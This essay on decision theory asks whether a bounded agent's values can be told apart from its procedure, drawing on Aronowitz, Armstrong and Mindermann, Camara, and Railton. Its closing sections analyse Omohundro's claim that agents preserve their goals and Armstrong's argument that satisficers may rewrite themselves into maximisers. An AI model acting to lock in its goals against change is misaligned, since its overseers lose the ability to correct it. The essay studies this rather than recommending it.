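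Aronowitz calls this the structural reading of the model. You have a fixed ranking of the dishes but can only sample it through noise, and the Lanzhou noodles give you a hint about the ranking. She contrasts this with a dispositional reading, adapted from Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*. Icard writes about belief, and proposes that a person's probability for an event can be her tendency to generate that event when she imagines what might happen. One illustration is the Galton box, in which pebbles fall through rows of pins and pile up in roughly a bell curve, although no part of the box stores the curve. Another is a network of five units that stand for objects in a room. With "window" and "lamp" switched on, the network generates a chair 81% of the time, but 0.81 isn't stored anywhere in it.

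Aronowitz applies this to preferences. On the dispositional reading, your preferences are your tendencies to rank options one way or another when you consult yourself, including any bias in how you do it. This reading leaves the mathematics and the behaviour unchanged but changes the way in which you are rational.

| | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Your preferences ignore irrelevant alternatives | yes | no |
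| You choose as well as anyone could with the information available to you | yes | no |
| Your choices always reflect your preferences | no | yes |

(Aronowitz adds that the condition about irrelevant alternatives may not even apply to a tendency, since a tendency isn't a ranking.)

On the structural reading, sampling is a way of finding out what you want, and you could replace it with a better method and still want the same things. On the dispositional reading, your way of sampling is part of what you want, much as, for Turner, being open to reminders is part of liking candy. Aronowitz tentatively suggests that someone who chose as you would after endlessly many samples would still be doing better by your own standards. If so, even the dispositional reading leaves some room for a mistaken choice.

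She doubts that decision theory can settle which reading is right, because it describes ideal agents only by what they do in each situation. Choosing the reading on which people are more rational would prejudge a question that psychologists are trying to answer. Finding a neat ranking written in the brain would count against the dispositional reading, but failing to find one wouldn't count against the structural reading, because the ranking could take another form. Simplicity favours one reading only in extreme cases. A fixed ranking would better explain someone's orders if they were almost perfectly consistent, and a tendency would be the better explanation if they were erratic, but most people are somewhere in between. The type of error may also matter, since noise that averages out over many samples fits the structural reading, while a persistent bias fits the dispositional one.

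Behaviour can distinguish some similar theories. *Learning What to Want* considers what happens when people return to the original choice after a reversal. If you learned something lasting about your tastes from the Lanzhou noodles, you should now choose the Xi'an noodles even from the two-dish menu. If the value of a dish depends on the menu, you should go back to the eggplant. To support the second prediction, the paper cites studies in which the effect occurred repeatedly. But this test can't separate Aronowitz's two readings, because they share a model and so make the same prediction.

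Aronowitz leaves open whether one reading is correct, and hopes that new standards for judging limited agents, such as standards of efficiency and partial coherence, will settle the question. If they do, what counts as part of an agent's preferences will depend partly on which standards we adopt. This is close to the view that the observer draws the line, although a defender of either reading could say that we discover the right standards rather than choose them.

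### The same problem for beliefs

Decision theory has an older problem of the same kind, because choices alone don't separate beliefs from values either. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a ticket that pays €10 if it rains and one that pays €10 if it stays dry. She may think that rain has a probability of 1/2 and value the money equally whether or not it rains. Or she may think that rain has a probability of 1/4 but value the money three times as much when it rains, because she would need a taxi. In the second case, the rain ticket is worth 1/4 × 3 to her and the dry ticket 3/4 × 1, which are equal.

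In general, her choices depend on the sum of P(s)u(a, s) over all states s, where P(s) is the probability of the state and u(a, s) is the utility of action a in that state. They therefore reveal only the product. For any other probabilities Q that are never zero, the utilities

u′(a, s) = P(s)u(a, s) / Q(s)

lead to exactly the same choices. Savage got a single set of probabilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world.

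Watching Ann learn doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose she sees dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. On the first description, her probability of rain rises to 2/3, so the rain ticket is worth twice as much to her as the other. On the second, her probability rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the tickets are worth 2/5 × 3 and 3/5 × 1, so the rain ticket is again worth twice as much.

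The difference matters to a helper who knows more about the weather than Ann. If an accurate forecast puts the chance of rain at 1/2, the helper should be indifferent between the tickets under the first description but buy the rain ticket under the second. To replace Ann's beliefs with better ones, the helper has to know which part of her is belief. Similarly, a delegate who wants to improve on the value-per-weight agent's search has to know which part of the agent is search.

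*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* mentions Vladimir Nesov's more radical version of the problem. If a probability function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, then two probability functions can also represent them, and one can mix these two until it's unclear which represents beliefs and which represents values. A comment on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggests that evolution may have favoured people who shared their starting beliefs as far as possible and differed mainly in values, because they could then pass on conclusions without passing on all their evidence.

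Icard attributes to David Lewis and Donald Davidson the idea that subjective probabilities are part of an interpreter's reconstruction of what guides a person. The interpreter ascribes the probabilities and utilities that make best sense of the person's choices. Anyone who thinks of beliefs this way could reasonably think of procedures the same way. But many people would say that there is a fact about whether Ann expects rain, which shows in what she says and what surprises her. They can defend a real difference between her values and her procedure in the same way, so the parallel supports the observer view only for someone who already holds it about beliefs.

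### Laws and initial conditions

Another objection is that the argument from simplicity proves too much. Physicists explain everything that happens, E, by laws of nature L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs are possible here as well: the laws might produce E from any initial conditions, or the initial conditions might be a complete list of events, with a law that makes whatever is on the list happen. These pairs are easy to write down given E, but few people conclude that physicists merely choose where the laws end and the initial conditions begin.

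A defender of the argument can reply that physicists are trying to predict events, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the agent does and still has to divide its policy into a planner and a reward function. That is a real difference, but physicists would want to know the laws even if they had a complete record of events. They also use the laws to work out what would have happened under other initial conditions, just as a planner specifies what the agent would have done if it had wanted something else.

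Physicists also have the advantage that the same laws apply to many different systems. We could similarly assume that many people share one planner and differ only in what they want. If their policies differ, the shared planner can't be one that ignores what people want. But everyone might still choose as badly as possible and want the opposite of what they seem to want. The comparison with physics shows that degenerate descriptions alone don't prove that the observer draws the line, but it doesn't show which description of an agent is correct or how to rule out the reversed one.

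### Treating something as having preferences

Armstrong accepts that the observer draws the line. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he says that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance works well for predicting who will win a game of Go against the program AlphaZero. Armstrong's "preference stance" allows the agent to be irrational, and we use it to find out what the agent prefers so that we can satisfy those preferences.

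Armstrong thinks that human preferences seem like plain facts because people instinctively take the same stance towards each other. We evolved to predict other people through empathy, using our own goals, so the descriptions that empathy produces seem simple to us. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, although a mind like Thor's is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong therefore expects that an AI system without human empathy could predict everything people do and still conclude, without being mistaken, that they are fully rational.

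A commenter called Veedrac replied with a comparison to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither choice is much simpler, so someone who tried to heat a room by maximising the number might freeze it. Some things are still really hotter than others. Veedrac argued that, similarly, the arbitrary choices in a reward function belong to the model, while it is an objective fact that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that it is enough for us to have preferences in a subjective sense. Veedrac then asked whether even an observer who completely understood conscious experience would fail to find them.

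Veedrac's reply is persuasive about agony. Someone who says that a screaming man enjoys his pain but is very bad at seeking it is wrong about the man, not just using an unusual scale. But feelings may not settle finer questions, such as whether you really prefer the eggplant or how much freedom the would-be emigrant would give up for security. The value-per-weight agent may have no feelings. The stance view is more plausible in these cases, and someone could accept it there while still holding that there is a fact about who is in pain.

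Armstrong and Mindermann are also hopeful about learning what people want. People regularly agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since behaviour and simplicity can't explain this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share further assumptions, which they call "normative assumptions". They hope that a small number of these would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. Researchers have tried several ways of inferring planners and rewards together. Human delegates already have normative assumptions, so a friend sent to fill the bag wouldn't wonder whether the sender secretly wanted it empty.

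Shared assumptions can also go unnoticed. In his talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept. The programmer says the article obviously isn't clickbait and fixes the "bug", which adds some of their own values to the filter. This usually works because the users have similar values. It works less well when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as a friend and a sender might about the value-per-weight rule.

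## Can a bounded agent always be redescribed as a perfect maximiser of something else?

A sender who likes the value-per-weight rule could claim that an agent using it makes no mistakes, because the agent exactly maximises some utility function other than total value. Economists call choices rationalisable if an exact maximiser of some utility function could have made them. If every bounded agent's choices were rationalisable, we could account for its procedure with a new utility function and describe the agent by its beliefs and values alone. We have to mention the procedure as well for any agent whose choices are not rationalisable, because no utility function over outcomes describes what that agent does.

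### New values for the same choices

The value-per-weight agent considers the items in the order A, B, C, D. (B and C have the same ratio, so we assume it takes B first.) An exact maximiser that values A at 8, B at 4, C at 2 and D at 1, instead of 9, 7, 7 and 10, fills every bag the same way. With a limit of 10, it takes A, worth 8, over B and C, which are worth 6 together. With a limit of 11, it takes A and B, and with a limit of 8, it takes A and leaves D.

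The new values work because each is larger than the sum of all the later ones. Any bundle with A is worth more than any bundle without it, and if two bundles both contain A or both lack it, the one with B is worth more than the one without.

The two agents always agree. If they filled some bag differently, there would be a first item in the order that only one of them packed. If the value-per-weight agent packed it, the maximiser could have packed the same earlier items plus this one, which would have been worth more than all the later items it packed together. If the maximiser packed it, the item fits alongside the earlier ones, so the value-per-weight agent would have added it when it got there. Both cases are impossible, so the bags must be the same.

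The argument requires that whenever a bundle is available to the agent, every part of it is available too. Weight limits and ordinary budgets guarantee this, but a shop that sells some items only as a set does not. In an ordinary shop, an agent with a limit of 11 takes A and B, although it could have taken C alone. In a shop that sells A and B only as a set, an agent that still considers items one at a time can't take either, so it takes C, although the set would fit within its limit. It has now chosen A and B over C in one shop and done the reverse in the other. An exact maximiser would do this only if the two options had equal utility.

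The match also fails if heavier packaging raises A's weight from 6 to 9. The same six bundles still fit in a bag with a limit of 10, but A's ratio falls from 1.5 to 1. That moves A to the end of the order, so the agent packs B and C. Since the agent now chooses differently from the same bundles, the 8-4-2-1 values describe it only while the weights stay fixed. The utility function that treated a default leaning as a taste had a similar weakness, since it matched the original agent at only one level of the penalty on deliberation.

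### The satisficer's list

The satisficer is harder to redescribe, because reversing its list can change its choice from A to B with C, even though the available bundles are the same. A utility function gives each bundle one number regardless of the list's order, so it can't rank A above B with C for one order and below it for the other.

If the order never changed, we could give the satisfactory bundles lower and lower numbers down the list, and the satisficer would always take the available bundle with the highest number. We could also give every satisfactory bundle a 1 and every other bundle a 0. The satisficer would then maximise utility whatever the order, which would only break ties. But this function doesn't predict whether the agent will end up with 9, 10 or 14, and it implies that the agent doesn't care which, though Simon's house seller, for example, does care.

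### What past purchases can show

An observer usually has only a finite record of an agent's choices. The agent reveals a preference for x over y if it chooses x when it could have chosen y. Leaving ties aside, some utility function fits the record if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycles.

Finding the best basket of goods within a budget can be computationally hard, which seems to make the economic theory of the consumer unrealistic. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that if any utility function explains a finite set of a consumer's choices, so does one that is easy to maximise. The 2010 working paper specifies that a program can maximise it in strongly polynomial time, which means roughly that the number of steps depends on how many quantities the problem contains and not on how large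 they are. They concluded that computational limits have "no empirical consequences" for consumer theory.

The bag example shows how this is possible, although their proof is about budgets. Suppose the agent that checks every bundle packs B and C when the limit is 10, and A and B when it is 11. Both choices maximise total value, but they also maximise a function that gives 2 to A with B, 1 to B with C, and 0 to everything else. To maximise that function, you only need to check whether A and B fit and, if they don't, whether B and C do. A longer record of choices may need a longer list of bundles, but never more bundles than there are choices in the record.

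We therefore can't conclude from a shopper's past purchases that she had to solve a hard problem. But the easy function need not be what she values, and it may be useless for predicting what she will do next. For example, with a limit of 9, the agent that checks everything would take D, while the function above gives 0 to every bundle that fits. Maximising total value is also still as hard as before. The theorem covers only records that some utility function already explains, so it doesn't apply to the satisficer whose list changed.

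### Choices from every menu

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), Modibo Camara considers what an agent would choose from every menu in a very large class, not just recorded ones. He calls its choices rational if they all maximise the expected value of a single continuous utility function. Each outcome has many parts, such as an investor's income from each of n assets, and the agent chooses among lotteries for each part. With two lotteries for each of 50 assets, the menu's description lists only 100 lotteries, but the agent can combine them into more than a thousand trillion portfolios. Choices are tractable if a program can make them in time polynomial in the length of that description.

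One tractable method is choice bracketing, which means making related decisions one at a time or in small groups instead of all together. The bracketing is narrow if the agent considers each decision separately.

Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her total income, which makes her averse to risk. Two assets will each pay her €1 if she picks the correct side of the same coin toss, and she picks heads or tails for each. If she picks heads for one and tails for the other, she gets €1 for certain and a utility of 1. If she picks heads for both, she gets €2 or nothing, and her expected utility is √2/2, or about 0.71. Each asset offers an even chance of €1 whichever side she picks, so if she brackets narrowly, judging each asset separately, she can't see the advantage of picking different sides. A risk-neutral investor loses nothing by bracketing narrowly, since either portfolio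 pays €1 on average.

Camara proves that this is a general pattern. Suppose an agent's choices are rational and tractable, and it treats the parts of an outcome as interchangeable, as an investor treats euros from different assets. Its utility function must then be a sum with a separate term for each part:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Narrow bracketing maximises such a function. If the function also depends only on total income, it must be a straight line, so the investor is risk-neutral. An investor who cares only about total income but is not risk-neutral must therefore either fail to maximise expected utility in some menus or take too long.

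This result assumes that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is, roughly, the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the two differ, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed they do.

His proof shows that an agent that could always find the best portfolio quickly could also solve a hard type of logic puzzle. In one such puzzle, a host gets a list of requests such as "invite Dan or leave out Eve" and tries to satisfy as many as possible. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method always finds the best guest list.

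Camara's simplest case is an agent that can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. The puzzle becomes a menu for this agent if each request is an equally likely state of the world and each guest is a choice between two lotteries. The "invite Dan" lottery gives a piece of fruit in every state whose request his presence would satisfy, and the "leave out Dan" lottery does the same for his absence. The agent eats in a state if at least one of its choices satisfies that state's request. Its expected utility is therefore the share of requests it satisfies, and the best combination of lotteries gives the best guest list. Camara shows that a similar translation exists for every utility function that treats the parts as interchangeable but isn't a sum.

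Shoppers don't treat all goods as interchangeable, which gives them more ways to choose. Someone deciding where to live may have more use for petrol in Los Angeles and for snow boots in Chicago. She can work out what she would buy in each city, one product at a time, and then compare the cities. With 10 cities and two versions of each of 1,000 products, she evaluates 20,000 combinations of city and product version instead of about 10³⁰² complete plans. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

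He proves that, without the assumption of interchangeable parts, rational and tractable choices still require a utility function in which few decisions interact. The test for such a function uses a network with a point for each decision and a line between any two that interact. Points can be deleted, or merged if they share a line, until every remaining point has a line to every other. The largest network this can produce must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Conversely, an agent can maximise any such function in polynomial time through dynamic choice bracketing if it can decide each part independently and calculate utilities efficiently.

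The proof that few decisions may interact assumes the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, solving a standard class of logic puzzles takes exponential time, even for a program given notes of moderate length prepared in advance for each puzzle size.

### Doing well without a utility function

The square-root investor can't maximise exactly, but she could look for a quick rule that always achieves a reasonable fraction of the best expected utility. Camara proves that, for the investor's objective and many others, no rational and tractable rule guarantees any fixed positive fraction as the number of decisions grows. One tractable rule that is not rationalisable does guarantee at least half. The impossibility result assumes that no polynomial-time program can solve the logic puzzles even with a crib sheet, written NP ⊄ P/poly. This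 conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the exponential time hypothesis.

An example adapted from Camara's proof has 100 assets and 102 equally likely states of the world. For each asset, the investor can choose a "shared" ticket, which pays €1 in states 101 and 102, or a "separate" ticket, which pays €1 only in the state with that asset's number. A shared ticket is twice as likely to pay, so an agent that brackets narrowly and likes money takes the shared ticket every time. It gets €100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise nothing, so the expected square root of its total payoff is about 0.20. Taking all the separate tickets pays €1 in 100 of the 102 states, for an expected square root of about 0.98. With 10,000 assets, the expected square root from the shared tickets is only 2% of that from the separate ones. Bracketing in small groups doesn't avoid the problem, because with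 enough decisions, many still don't interact, and Camara builds a bad menu from those.

The rule that guarantees half is a greedy algorithm. It goes through the assets in order and, for each one, picks the ticket that most increases the expected square root of total income, given the tickets already chosen, as if all later assets would pay nothing. In this example it takes a shared ticket first. A second shared ticket would pay only when the investor already had €1, so it would add 2(√2 − 1)/102, or about 0.83/102. A separate ticket adds 1/102, so the rule takes separate tickets from then on and achieves 101/102, the best possible value.

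The greedy rule can do worse in other menus, but it always achieves at least half the best portfolio's value if the objective never decreases with income and has diminishing returns, meaning that extra income adds less when the investor already has more. If the best portfolio were added to the greedy one, each of its tickets would add no more than it would have added when the greedy rule reached that asset, and the rule picked a ticket that added at least as much. The best portfolio would therefore add no more than the greedy portfolio is worth, so the two together are worth at most twice the greedy one. Because extra income never lowers the objective, the best portfolio alone is worth no more than the two together, and so at most twice the greedy one.

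The greedy rule resembles the agent with values 8, 4, 2 and 1, because it makes its first decision without considering the later ones. A fixed set of values can reproduce this behaviour when the agent chooses between whole items, but not when it chooses between lotteries, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a better result in the first decision takes priority over a certain gain in the second. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as a gamble ranked between them.

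The greedy investor can arguably still be described as maximising something, with infinitely steep priorities. But Camara also describes a rule whose choices don't follow any fixed ranking of portfolios. It runs both the greedy algorithm and any given rational and tractable rule, then takes whichever portfolio is better by the investor's true objective, so it never does worse than either.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to read a bounded agent's goals off its choices. If a quick investor's choices from every menu fit a utility function exactly, the function isn't her square-root objective, and she does very badly by that objective in some menus. If she guarantees herself half of the best payoff, no utility function fits her choices. But the theorem does not show that values are separate from procedures, because Camara assumes that the investor has an objective apart from how she chooses.

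In *Tractable Choice* (2023), a short summary of this work, Camara answers two objections. The first is that people are not computers. He replies that the results require only that people can't quickly solve the hard puzzles, and that if someone could make the intractable choices, we could use her to solve those puzzles. The second is that complexity theory concentrates on worst cases. Camara imagines an algorithm that takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for a worse answer. Her choices would be tractable and almost always the best, but the usual definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, and he thinks that definition should change. This is a fair reply, but it also shows how strict the theorems are, since such a person might be described very well as maximising the function with occasional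 failures.

### Why the two results are compatible

Echenique and colleagues found that computational limits make no difference to consumer theory, while Camara found that they greatly restrict what a rational agent can want. The results differ mainly because Echenique and colleagues consider a finite record of choices. A utility function that is easy to maximise only has to match those choices and can differ from the original function elsewhere. Camara's agent must have a choice for every pair of lotteries, and these choices determine its utility function except for its scale and zero point, so no easier function can replace it. As Camara points out, a program can memorise the best choices for any finite list of menus, so tractability alone doesn't restrict what an agent chooses from them.

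The two papers also study different kinds of choice. In consumer theory, the shopper knows what she will get, and the budget makes the problem hard. Camara's results depend on risk. If outcomes were certain and the investor could decide about each asset independently, she could take the highest income from each. Her choice is hard because lotteries may pay in the same states or in different ones.

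Someone who infers an agent's values from its past behaviour has only a finite record, so the result of Echenique and colleagues is a reason not to read too much into that record. Camara's results matter more to someone who knows the agent's program and wants to find out whether any utility function describes everything the agent would do.

### How people bracket

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people made two choices at the same time. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the certain gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they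 win or lose. When people saw the combined gambles, they all chose the better one.

No utility function that increases with total money explains the popular pair of choices. A sum of two functions, one for each decision, can explain them, but only by treating a dollar from one gamble as different from a dollar from the other. Camara notes that a utility function rationalising bracketing may have this odd feature.

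The experiment shows that many people don't combine their decisions, but it can't confirm that they bracket narrowly. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tests for both. Participants allocated money between risky assets, divided money between two other people, or shopped for fictitious goods that the experimenters exchanged for cash at set rates. Many decisions had two parts, each with its own budget, and only the total across both parts mattered.

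To see why the parts interact, suppose you have €6 to spend in each of two shops. In the first shop, apples cost €1 and oranges €2. In the second, apples cost €2 and oranges €1. If you like equal numbers of each fruit and treat each shop separately, you buy two of each in both shops and go home with four apples and four oranges. If you combine the budgets, you buy only the cheaper fruit in each shop and go home with six of each.

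Ellis and Freeman's tests don't assume particular tastes, as a 2023 draft of their paper explains. To test for narrow bracketing, they treated each part as a separate observation and checked whether the revealed preferences ran in a circle. To test for broad bracketing, or considering all the parts together, they did the same with the combined budgets and total purchases. In the published results, 40–43% of participants, depending on the experiment, were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither exactly. After adjusting for how precisely each model predicts choices, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants, broad bracketing 13% and an intermediate model 6%.

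An observer who ignores bracketing can badly misread what people want. In one decision in the 2023 draft, participants split $16 between two strangers in one part and $12 between the same two strangers in the other. Those who bracketed broadly gave the first stranger $14 of the $16, and gave the second the remaining $2 and all of the $12, so each stranger got $14. Those who bracketed narrowly divided the $16 almost equally. Both groups cared about equality, but a utility function fitted to the $16 split alone would suggest that only the narrow bracketers did.

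The shopping experiment is useful because the experimenters set the value of each bundle. In the two-part decisions, the narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than the broad bracketers. It seems more natural to say that they missed some of the money than that they valued the contents of each shop separately and were willing to pay for it. Some of them had not simply overlooked the other part, since about a quarter in an online follow-up used a calculator to work out the value of bundles that they could get only by combining the parts. Prompting people to examine both parts got more of them to look but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly.

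These experiments support Camara's assumption that bracketing is common, but not his explanation of it, because decisions with two parts are not intractable. People may have learned the habit in larger problems, where combining every decision is too hard, but the experiments don't test this.

### Utility functions over whole histories

We can always find a utility function that an agent maximises by changing what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a complete history, including every list the agent saw and every action it took, we can assign 1 to histories in which the agent always acts as it actually would, and 0 to all others. The satisficer and the greedy investor each exactly maximise the function defined this way for them. So would a stone, if lying still counted as an action. The reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann built from a policy works in the same way.

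The utility function that a bounded agent perfectly maximises can be far more complex than the agent. Suppose an agent fills bags by checking every possible bundle and packing the most valuable, except in one bag out of ten, where it packs a bundle at random. A short program with a source of random numbers can do this. Maximising total value doesn't explain all the agent's choices, because sooner or later it packs a bad bundle. A function that ranks each actual choice above every alternative has to specify every lapse, so it gets longer as the number of bags grows.

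Saying that the agent maximises total value except when it lapses would be simpler, but the exception describes the agent's procedure. One could also add notes to the history, such as "the agent packed this bag at random", and give utility to actions that match their notes. This would make the utility function short again, but for it to work with every agent, the notes would have to be able to describe any procedure an agent might use, so the description of the outcome would include the procedure.

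If an agent never acts at random, the utility function need not be much longer than the agent's own program, since it only has to run the program and check that the actions match. But we can't write that function down without already knowing the program, and it predicts nothing that the program doesn't. If we have only watched the agent fill ten bags, we can construct functions over histories that fit all ten and predict any choice we like for the eleventh.

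The 8-4-2-1 values are not trivial in this way, because they predict what the agent will pack at every weight limit. They would have been wrong if the agent had taken D when the limit was 8, and they were wrong when A's packaging became heavier. A utility function can fail like this only if we decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the choices.

Outcomes can still include how the agent decides. Sen's guest, who won't grab the best chair, will probably also leave the largest slice of cake unless the host serves it to her. Including who chose in the outcome therefore helps to predict what she will do in other situations. But giving the satisficer utility for following its list adds nothing to what we already knew from the list and the standard.

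## What the agent would do if the limit were lifted

As long as the weights stay fixed, the value-per-weight agent and the exact maximiser with values 8, 4, 2 and 1 fill every bag in the same way, so we can't tell them apart from any record of their packing. We might be able to if both had unlimited computing power. When the bag holds 10, the maximiser would still take A, because A is the best bundle by its own values. If the value-per-weight agent cares about total value and starts checking every bundle, it will switch from A to B and C. This suggests that an agent's procedure is whatever it would change if computation were free, and the rest is what it values.

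### Giving the agent more time

Extra time alone doesn't change what the value-per-weight agent chooses. It goes through the items in order, packs what fits and stops, so on a faster machine it still takes A, only sooner. A satisficer with a fixed standard of 9 also takes the same bundle as before. Simon thought that people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find. A satisficer that did this would keep searching until it reached B and C, but only because its program already included a rule for raising the standard.

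Some agents have a built-in use for extra time. Russell and Subramanian's program, which keeps doubling its own deadline, runs a longer procedure whenever nobody has interrupted it. We can find out what such an agent would do with more time by letting it run. But someone has to choose a better procedure to replace the value-per-weight agent's current one, and there are several candidates.

| Replacement procedure | What it packs when the limit is 10 |
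|---|---|
| Start with A and swap one item for a more valuable one until no swap helps | D |
| The same, but one item may also make way for two | B and C |
| Check every bundle and take the highest total value | B and C |
| Check every bundle and take the highest value per unit of weight | A |

The first three procedures aim at total value and differ only in how widely they search. Any method that keeps raising the total, and can eventually reach every bundle, ends with B and C. The fourth aims at the ratio. One argument for it is that the agent's own program calculates ratios and never adds up a total. But if the bag held 11, the fourth procedure would pack A alone, at a ratio of 1.5, while the agent packs A and B. Different improvements therefore lead to the same choice once we have decided what counts as an improvement, but we hoped to learn that from the test.

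Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. A policy can specify what an agent does with each amount of computing power, and every reward function is compatible with this longer policy. An agent that switches to B and C when the limit is lifted might want an empty bag and have become even worse at getting one. Someone who already rules out such descriptions can use the test to choose between total value and the 8-4-2-1 values, but the test won't persuade anyone who thinks that the observer decides what counts as a preference and what counts as a way of optimising.

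### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

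In Railton's account, the informed self advises the actual self instead of replacing it. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for rules of thumb, but it might well advise its limited self to pack by value per weight when there are 40,000 items. Similarly, the crossword solver's informed self may want her actual self to work from the clues. We would miss both pieces of advice if we asked only what the improved agents would do themselves.

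David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. To compare all the lives open to her, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. In 1994, Sobel gave the example of an Amish life led by someone who doesn't know what else society offers, which a person who remembers other lives can't experience. She might live the lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and then recovered all the memories at once, it isn't clear why we should trust her reaction. Rosati argued in 1995 that taking in so much information would also change the person's character. The person as she is now might reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should determine what is good for her.

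These objections matter little in the bag example, where more computation reveals only what follows from the agent's existing beliefs. An agent can learn that 7 and 7 make 14 without becoming a different sort of agent. The objections matter more when people have to think in order to form a preference. Even if the would-be emigrant had a thousand years to weigh freedom against security, her conclusion might depend on whom she talked to first. There would then be no single answer to what she would want if she thought for longer.

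In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a proposal similar to Railton's. He wanted a powerful AI system to act on people's "extrapolated volition", which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, a helper who follows his extrapolated volition gives him box B. Yudkowsky recognised that people's extrapolated volitions might diverge, and wanted the system to act where they agreed. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also recommends theories based on ideal preferences as a promising approach to machine ethics, because human values are complex and difficult to specify.

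Thinking faster only requires more computation, but becoming more like the person one wishes to be also requires an opinion about which changes would be improvements, and the person being improved supplies it. We could likewise ask the value-per-weight agent whether it would rather become better at achieving a high total or more faithful to its ratios.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

If an agent can change its own code, we can tell whether its way of optimising is part of its preferences by looking at the changes it makes. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it will only build, or turn itself into, agents that think as it does in that respect. An agent is merely reflectively consistent if it would accept a successor like itself but might also accept a different kind.

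Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will try to preserve their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his reasoning: an agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self is still pursuing it. Suppose an agent that cares about total value must decide what kind of agent will pack tomorrow's bag, which holds 10. A successor that exactly maximises the 8-4-2-1 values would take A, which is worth only 9 to the present agent. A successor that keeps the present values and checks every bundle would get 14. The agent would therefore choose to keep its utility function and, if it currently packs by value per weight, replace its procedure. This is what we would expect if procedures were only a means to an end. But to make this choice, the agent must be able to compare 9 with 14, and the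 value-per-weight program never calculates either total.

### Satisficers with no reason to stay satisficers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has an easy way to meet its standard, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. (The satisficers here require a certain level of *expected* utility.) A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

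E[U with a maximiser in charge] ≥ E[U with a satisficer in charge]

If only a complicated strategy would meet the standard, it may be easier for the satisficer to become a maximiser and leave the maximiser to find the strategy.

This inequality means that a satisficer may accept the change, but not that it always has a reason to make it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to meet its standard is content to stay as it is. The bag satisficer is satisfied with A, worth 9, and would be equally satisfied with a successor that packed B and C.

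Another commenter, BruceyB, described a satisficer that does have a reason to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because that meets her standard, so the show is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 to her, which falls short. If she first turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the 9, and the show would be worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her standard. But she needs to change only because she decides one step at a time. If she could commit to a plan for the whole show, she could plan to refuse the 9 and remain a satisficer.

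A third commenter objected that Armstrong had left the standard out of the utility function, so the agent would treat it as an unwanted restriction. If Sally's utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips, she wouldn't care whether she got 9 or 10. If more than 10 were worth nothing to her, she would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that these agents are already maximisers, with bounded utility functions, and that the disagreement was about words.

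The two kinds of agent do, however, treat gambles differently. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips amounts to an expected 10, which is enough for a satisficer that wants an expected 9. For an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.000009, and it would much rather have one paperclip for certain. If the agents could rewrite themselves, the one with the capped utility function would have a reason to keep the cap, while the satisficer might give up its standard. What an agent keeps can therefore show whether "good enough" is part of what it values or only part of how it chooses.

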